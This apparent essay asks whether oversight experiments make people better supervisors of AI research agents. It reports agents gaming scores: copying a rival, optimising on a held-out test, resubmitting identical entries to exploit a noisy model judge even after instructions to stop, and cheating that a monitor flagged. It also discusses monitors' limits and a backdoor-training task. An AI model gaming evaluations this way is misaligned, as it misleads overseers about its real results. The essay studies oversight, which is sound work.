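The first task was to teach a model groups of made-up associations, such as a colour, an animal and a shape that belong together, without damaging its other abilities. The researcher in charge, who knew the subject well, reported that every agent had stayed focused and done valuable work, and the steadily rising scores supported this. But the check-ins showed that one agent had abandoned its own experiment to copy a competitor, and another had started optimising directly for the test that was meant to be held out. A third had decided that the scores were mostly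 noise and submitted more than ten nearly identical entries, hoping one would score well by chance. When asked, it said it would have stopped much earlier without the competition.

None of this ruined the result, so the researcher's overall verdict may well have been right, but the description of how the agents got there was wrong. Arcadia Impact suspects that researchers who already have an impression of a run ask an AI to search the logs for what they expect to find. Recchia's freelancers made a similar mistake when they looked for confirmation of the model's answer.

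The third case involved the opposite mistake. The agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions had taken over the AI safety community, and language models judged the drafts. The judges were inconsistent, giving one draft 5.75 on one occasion and 3.0 on another. The agents soon noticed and began resubmitting the same text to try to get a higher score. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The researchers told the agents to try something new, changed the scoring, and supplied a better draft, but each time the agents went back to resubmitting.

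The team then repeated the experiment with a different Claude model and no interventions. The agents behaved much the same way, and the researcher dismissed the whole run, though it contained some real research. One agent that had restarted with an empty memory stopped resubmitting and collected data from the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research. When it lost first place, it went back to trying to raise its score. Other agents used outside models to test their claims.

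The remaining case succeeded, partly by accident. The task was to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, that would survive further training. The agents reached the maximum score almost immediately, so they invented harder tests and worked on those instead. Arcadia Impact judged the final result correct and useful, and the agents did roughly the same in a second run. The team thinks these agents did good research because they could not raise their score any further.

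Three runs, chosen as illustrations, can't show how often researchers misjudge their agents. In the check-ins, an agent could lie, and asking about the competition may suggest to it that the competition is a problem. A record of what the agent submitted is better evidence than its answers, and in the first case the record supported the agent's account. Arcadia Impact also notes that the blog task had a fixed conclusion, which may have encouraged the agents to take honesty less seriously.

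### Supervision with the answers available

The people in these studies spent much of their effort designing tests. They had to find tasks where the weak and strong models differed enough, remove the shortcuts they could think of, and choose which data to hold back. Wen and colleagues expect test design to replace proposing and trying ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research.

Agents are not yet good at designing tests by themselves. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to write difficult benchmarks for other research agents. Without help, it produced one on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100. The score fell to 83 when people gave the agent a single sentence of direction, and to 66 when they gave it detailed instructions and selected source material for a test about replies to peer reviewers. These figures are rough, because each benchmark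 had just ten tasks and the agent worked unaided in only one run, but they suggest that detailed human knowledge still helps more than a vague instruction.

The supervisors also practised auditing. In April, they had to recognise tricks they had not anticipated, much as they would when supervising a more capable system. By August, a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 was doing most of the auditing. It searched all 1,601 attempts and flagged 39 for cheating, mostly for rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that this monitor caught most of the cheating, because these models still tend to reveal such plans in their written reasoning. However, Li and colleagues found current agents inadequate at locating hacks in research, and nobody planted known cheats among the 1,601 attempts to see how many the monitor would miss.

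*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If so, that would help the research, but auditors would get less practice at catching the cheating that remained.

Wen and colleagues found most of the agents' ideas simple and intuitive, and spent far less time understanding and checking them than they would have needed to invent them. They called a few "alien". One of these kept only the half of the training examples whose weak labels best matched how the strong model already grouped similar conversations. The combination is unusual, but a specialist can follow every part of it. Wen and colleagues expect ideas to become much harder to verify if developers reward agents only for results, and suggest training agents to explain themselves clearly.

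The supervisors got almost no practice at working without ground truth, because they could see every method's PGR on the test. They had to check whether high scores were legitimate, but they never had to judge from the method alone whether it would work. Their experience with Sonnet 4 suggests that such a judgment would have been difficult, since they thought a method promising enough to try on that production model and it made no measurable difference.

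Arcadia Impact's blog task came closest because it had no answer key, and it also went worst. Bowkis and colleagues cite the April experiment as an example of early automation. At a later stage, they expect agents to propose new measures, as Burns and colleagues did with PGR, while people assess the results much as a funding body assesses the work it funds.

Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could help train agents for fuzzy work, such as deciding the scope of a research project. Someone would then have to choose a method for a task with no answer key. The researchers could adapt the experiment to practice this by ranking the agents' methods using only the code and write-ups, before seeing the PGRs, and then checking how closely their ranking matched them.

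## Do these experiments make the people who run them better supervisors?

Participants, researchers and the institutions that employ them could each learn something different from these experiments. Participants practise judging answers, but most work on one study and then leave, so what they learn is useful later only if somebody writes it down. Researchers practise designing tests and interpreting scores. Institutions keep the rating software, the instructions for judges and the rules for combining their verdicts, even when staff change.

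Researchers sometimes take part in their own experiments. Six of the 19 people who debated and judged for Michael and colleagues were on the research team. Weak-to-strong experiments that use only models have no human judges, so only the researchers and their institution can improve.

An institution can improve its supervision even if no individual judge improves. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known developments in science and technology. The researchers tried several ways of combining a group's verdicts. Weighted voting worked best, with accuracy rising from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. A laboratory could adopt a voting rule like this without training anyone.

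### Cotra's argument from know-how

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra compared alignment with engineering, where much of the progress comes from building and improving prototypes. Cotra expected any successful approach to rely on human feedback, with AI tools extending it beyond what people can judge alone. The outcome would then depend on many small details, such as how much practice judges get, how to combine their answers, how to catch careless work, and whether researchers can collect good feedback without building a new platform each time.

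Cotra's example was a 2020 project at OpenAI on summarising Reddit posts. The researchers had to work out how to check quality, combine ratings, put the question in easier ways, and train the raters. The resulting model wrote better summaries than Reddit users had written for their own posts. Khan and colleagues also had to refine their set-up before their main debate experiment. They spent five weeks on seven smaller experiments, each with new questions because a judge can't answer the same question twice. Another team could save much of that time by starting from their procedure.

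One reader of the post or its earlier draft objected that the know-how would develop anyway. Cotra agreed that most of it would, but thought that getting it sooner was still valuable, and guessed that without a deliberate push there would be less of this work and it would come a couple of years later. Events since then support both of them. Developers now routinely train assistants on human feedback. But Bodkin and colleagues found no scalable oversight in production at any leading lab, which suggests that commercial demand has not produced much practice at supervising work that people can't judge.

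The same reader worried that most of the effort would go into making a model good at one job, such as giving medical advice, and that this would teach researchers little about alignment. Cotra replied that a useful model was only a sign that the researchers had picked a hard enough problem, and that they should skip turning it into a product.

A more serious objection was that the practice might teach researchers to impress people. If human feedback alone decides whether a project has succeeded, its results will look good to people whether or not they are good. The commenter who raised this exempted sandwiching, because experts check the result, but saw an 80% chance that nobody could solve sandwiching in a general way without major conceptual progress. Cotra thought that attempts to solve it could contribute to that progress, and the commenter expected even failed attempts to teach researchers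 something.

Cotra's description of the daily work suggests a limit on what people can learn from it. The work would be mostly engineering, dealing with contractors and common-sense problem-solving, and a good software engineer could perhaps retrain for it in six to twelve months. Lead researchers, however, "may need to bring taste and research judgment". Supervising research depends most on these abilities, and Cotra expected people to have them before they started.

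### When does experience produce skill?

People can do a job for decades without getting better at it. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, tried to work out when an experienced person's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied people who make good decisions quickly, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree, but they settled on the same two conditions:

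- The environment must be regular, so that the cues a person can notice have a stable relationship with what happens next.
- The person must have had prolonged practice, with feedback that is quick and unambiguous.

Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions, and some could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests did. Experts who make long-term political forecasts don't meet them, and in a study that lasted about fifteen years, they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. *Expertise in Decision Making*, a later handbook chapter by Larrick and Feiler, adds that the two conditions are connected, because experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

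| | Judges in Bowman's experiment | Researchers testing training methods | Supervisors of superhuman research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable cues | Yes, with one model and one kind of question | Partly, since new models and datasets behave differently | Doubtful, since the systems keep changing |
| Quick, clear feedback | The correct answer after every question | A score after each test | Rare, and a missed fault may stay hidden |
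| Practice | 100 questions with the model | Many training runs | Perhaps little before the next model arrives |

Participants in these experiments get feedback that they would not get when supervising superhuman research, but without it they would have little chance of learning anything. The experiments make them better supervisors only if the skill they gain lasts after the feedback stops and the model changes.

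Suppose a model gives 400 answers, of which 100 are wrong. It describes its sources vaguely in 60 of the wrong answers and 30 of the right ones. A reviewer who sees the correct answers afterwards will learn that vague sourcing is a warning sign, because 60 of the 90 answers that have it are wrong, compared with 40 of the other 310, or 13%. A new model then takes on harder questions. It also gets 100 of 400 wrong, but it always describes its sources precisely. The reviewer sees no warning signs and expects about 13% of the answers to be wrong, when the real figure is 25%. The reviewer would probably notice the higher error rate after a few dozen answers if still shown the correct ones, but might never find out otherwise.

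Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting them. Something similar could happen to a research supervisor if AI agents build on every result the supervisor approves. Later papers would agree with the approved results because they started from the same assumptions, so the supervisor's record would look excellent even if those results were wrong.

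Even real skill may cover only part of a job. Kahneman and Klein mention auditors, who can be expert at checking hard data such as unpaid invoices but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. A researcher who has become good at finding leaked labels may be no better at judging whether an honesty test measures honesty, and may not realise it.

Scientific training doesn't remove the problem either. In a study that Kahneman began with Amos Tversky in 1969, experts in research methods, including two who had written statistics textbooks, said how many cases they would use in various experiments. They relied on intuition and chose the wrong numbers, although they knew the relevant rules. Kahneman and Tversky advised researchers to calculate the number instead.

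As that advice suggests, the two conditions apply only to intuitive judgements, and a supervisor of AI research can often stop to calculate, rerun an experiment or read the code. But nobody can check everything this way, so the supervisor still has to judge by intuition which results deserve a closer look. Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to that judgement.

### Do judges get better with practice?

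The human oversight studies were mostly designed to compare methods, so they provide little direct evidence about learning.

Michael and colleagues gave their judges good conditions for it. The experiment ran from February to August 2023, and judges saw the correct answer after every debate so that they could adjust their strategy. Judges also competed on a leaderboard under this scoring rule:

score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of times the judge continued the debate

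The scoring rule penalizes overconfidence heavily. A judge who moves from 90% to 99% gains about 0.14 points if the answer is right and loses about 3.3 if it is wrong, so moving raises a judge's average score only if they are right more than 96% of the time. Judges could see the possible scores on screen before deciding. Their confidence matched their accuracy fairly well overall, but they were still overconfident when they were most certain. These results cover the whole study, so they don't show whether the overconfidence shrank with practice.

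Michael and colleagues did identify a kind of mistake that they thought more training could reduce. In a third of their mistakes, judges had ended the debate after a single round or immediately after changing their minds, so the debaters could not answer the judge's final reasoning. The penalty for another round was only 0.05 points, while raising a judge's justified confidence from 90% to 95% would add about 0.18 points on average.

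Khan and colleagues provide weaker evidence. When they pooled their seven preliminary experiments with the final one, the results were comparable to those of the final one alone. This shows no sign of a large improvement over the period, but changes to the questions and some of the debaters between experiments could have hidden one.

Other studies measured how judges changed during a single case. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports Brier scores, the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25.

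| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| Consultancy | 0.266 | 0.335 |

Debate took judges from doing slightly worse than if they had always said they were unsure to doing slightly better, while listening to one adviser made them much worse. This shows that the form of the help affects whether people's confidence is justified, but it doesn't show that anyone would bring better judgement to the next case.

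Carro and colleagues deliberately ruled out learning from one case to the next by having each person judge only one debate. Across their main experiment, judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. They also tested a kind of transfer by asking some people about a different claim on the same topic. For instance, someone might read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then answer a question about an accident in 2000. Accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, but their own test gave a p-value of 1.0, so the rise is no real evidence of transfer, although Carro and colleagues describe it as the benefit carrying over. Even a clear result would have shown only that people had applied a new belief to a related question, not that they had become better judges.

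Recchia and colleagues have data that could help answer this question. Their freelancers answered the 48 questions in random order, so a change in performance between the early and late questions would reflect the people and not the difficulty. The paper compares the two groups, and the stages of work on each question, but not a person's first questions with their last. One person's record would show very little because GPT-4 was wrong only 12 times. Someone who improved might go from catching two of six errors in the first half to three of six in the second. Across all 106 people, an improvement of that size would be easy to see.

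Their earlier experiment comes closer to testing whether one group of judges can pass its know-how to another. People in it had been taught the tricks Bowman's participants used, but they still did worse than the model alone. There was no group without the advice, so the advice may have helped a little, but clearly not enough for people to match the model.

The judges in these studies did not go on to review research, so the studies can't show whether practice at judging answers makes people better at reviewing research.

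### Good habits or unearned confidence

The best argument that researchers learn from running these experiments is that they form habits, which may outlast any particular model. Someone who has watched agents raise a score in ways that nobody predicted has good reason to distrust a single measure, hold back some data for testing and look for shortcuts before believing a result. A reader of Cotra's draft suggested another useful habit, which is to list the conditions under which a method worked before assuming that it will keep working. Those conditions might include a model too weak to understand its supervisors' psychology, or test questions that closely resembled the training ones.

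Anthropic's researchers made their August 2026 study harder to game after what happened in April, which is some evidence that researchers learn from running these experiments. But they had the answers both times, so this is evidence that they became better at designing tests, not that they could supervise without the answers.

A fair trial would compare people who have run such experiments with equally able researchers who haven't. Both groups would review AI-written papers from an unfamiliar field, some with planted faults, and would get no feedback. If the experienced group did no better, that would be strong evidence that habits from the experiments don't carry over to supervision.

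Some of the papers would have to be sound, as these invented results show.

| | Flags 10 faulty papers | Flags 10 sound papers |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced reviewers | 8 | 6 |
| Inexperienced reviewers | 5 | 3 |

The experienced reviewers catch more faults, but they also reject twice as many good papers. They are more suspicious but hardly any better at telling good papers from faulty ones. Suspicion may be useful when a missed fault would be catastrophic, but people can be told to be suspicious instead of spending years on experiments.

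One 2025 proposal was a blinded test of this general kind, in which AI safety researchers would receive faulty research or a faulty model and try to find the flaws. If they missed fairly simple flaws, nobody should expect them to catch subtle ones. Its author later decided the specific design mostly wouldn't work, but still thought something similar was worth trying.

The opposing view is that these experiments mainly make people confident, and that this confidence comes from cases where they could check the answers. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt that he could tell how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt that he understood each candidate. If he stayed confident despite feedback about failure, a supervisor with a record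 of real successes could be even harder to convince of a mistake.

Confidence is also a poor guide to how good the evidence is. According to Kahneman and Klein, it often depends on whether the information fits together, regardless of its quality, so people become too confident when their evidence is flimsy and repetitive. A large set of AI-written papers that share one mistaken assumption would fit together very well, so a supervisor could become too confident in them.

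Researchers could test this view. If it is right, experienced supervisors should become overconfident as the tasks get harder and the feedback stops, and more so than beginners. If the conclusions they called 90% certain were still right about 90% of the time, the worry would be much weaker. Both views could be true of the same person. Someone might become very good at finding shortcuts in a dataset and, because of that success, too sure about what a safety test means.

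### Early success and complacency

A related worry concerns the period when AI systems that do research are close to human level. Supervisors who rarely find faults have less reason to look hard for them, so after months of success they may hand over more of the work and check less of it, just before the systems become too capable for the same checks to catch their errors. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that human operators become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge.

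A good record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a supervisor checks 200 pieces of work and finds no faults. Even if the checks catch every fault, a system that is wrong 1.5% of the time would produce a clean record about once in twenty. If the checks catch only half the faults, a system that is wrong 3% of the time would produce a clean record just as often, and about 300 of its next 10,000 results would be faulty. The record is also very weak evidence about a new model.

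The main reply, from Cotra's post, is that the alternative is worse. If researchers work hard on supervising today's models, they are more likely to meet the serious problems while the models are still too weak to cause a catastrophe and there is time to study them. Cotra contrasted this with a world in which people had "essentially procrastinated", doing only what commercial products required, and would have to learn in an emergency. Even a reader who was very pessimistic about humanity's chances agreed with that part of the argument.

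The reply gives a convincing reason to practise. People who had never supervised a capable model would not know how agents game a score or how long a careful review takes, and they could be just as complacent as people who had. But it doesn't show that every kind of practice helps. Supervisors who nearly always succeed in practice could become less watchful than those who regularly approve faulty work and then find out. Researchers could test this by slipping known faults into a long run of good work and recording whether supervisors catch fewer of them over the weeks. A steady detection rate would be evidence against the complacency argument, while a falling one would show how often supervisors need reminding that they can be wrong.

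Institutions can do something about this in the meantime. In Klein's "premortem", a team about to commit to a plan imagines that it has already failed disastrously. Everyone spends two minutes writing down why, and the leader is the first to read out a reason. People think of more criticisms when they take failure as certain, and the exercise makes it acceptable to voice doubts that groups tend to suppress after settling on a plan. A team could do the same before trusting a new AI researcher.
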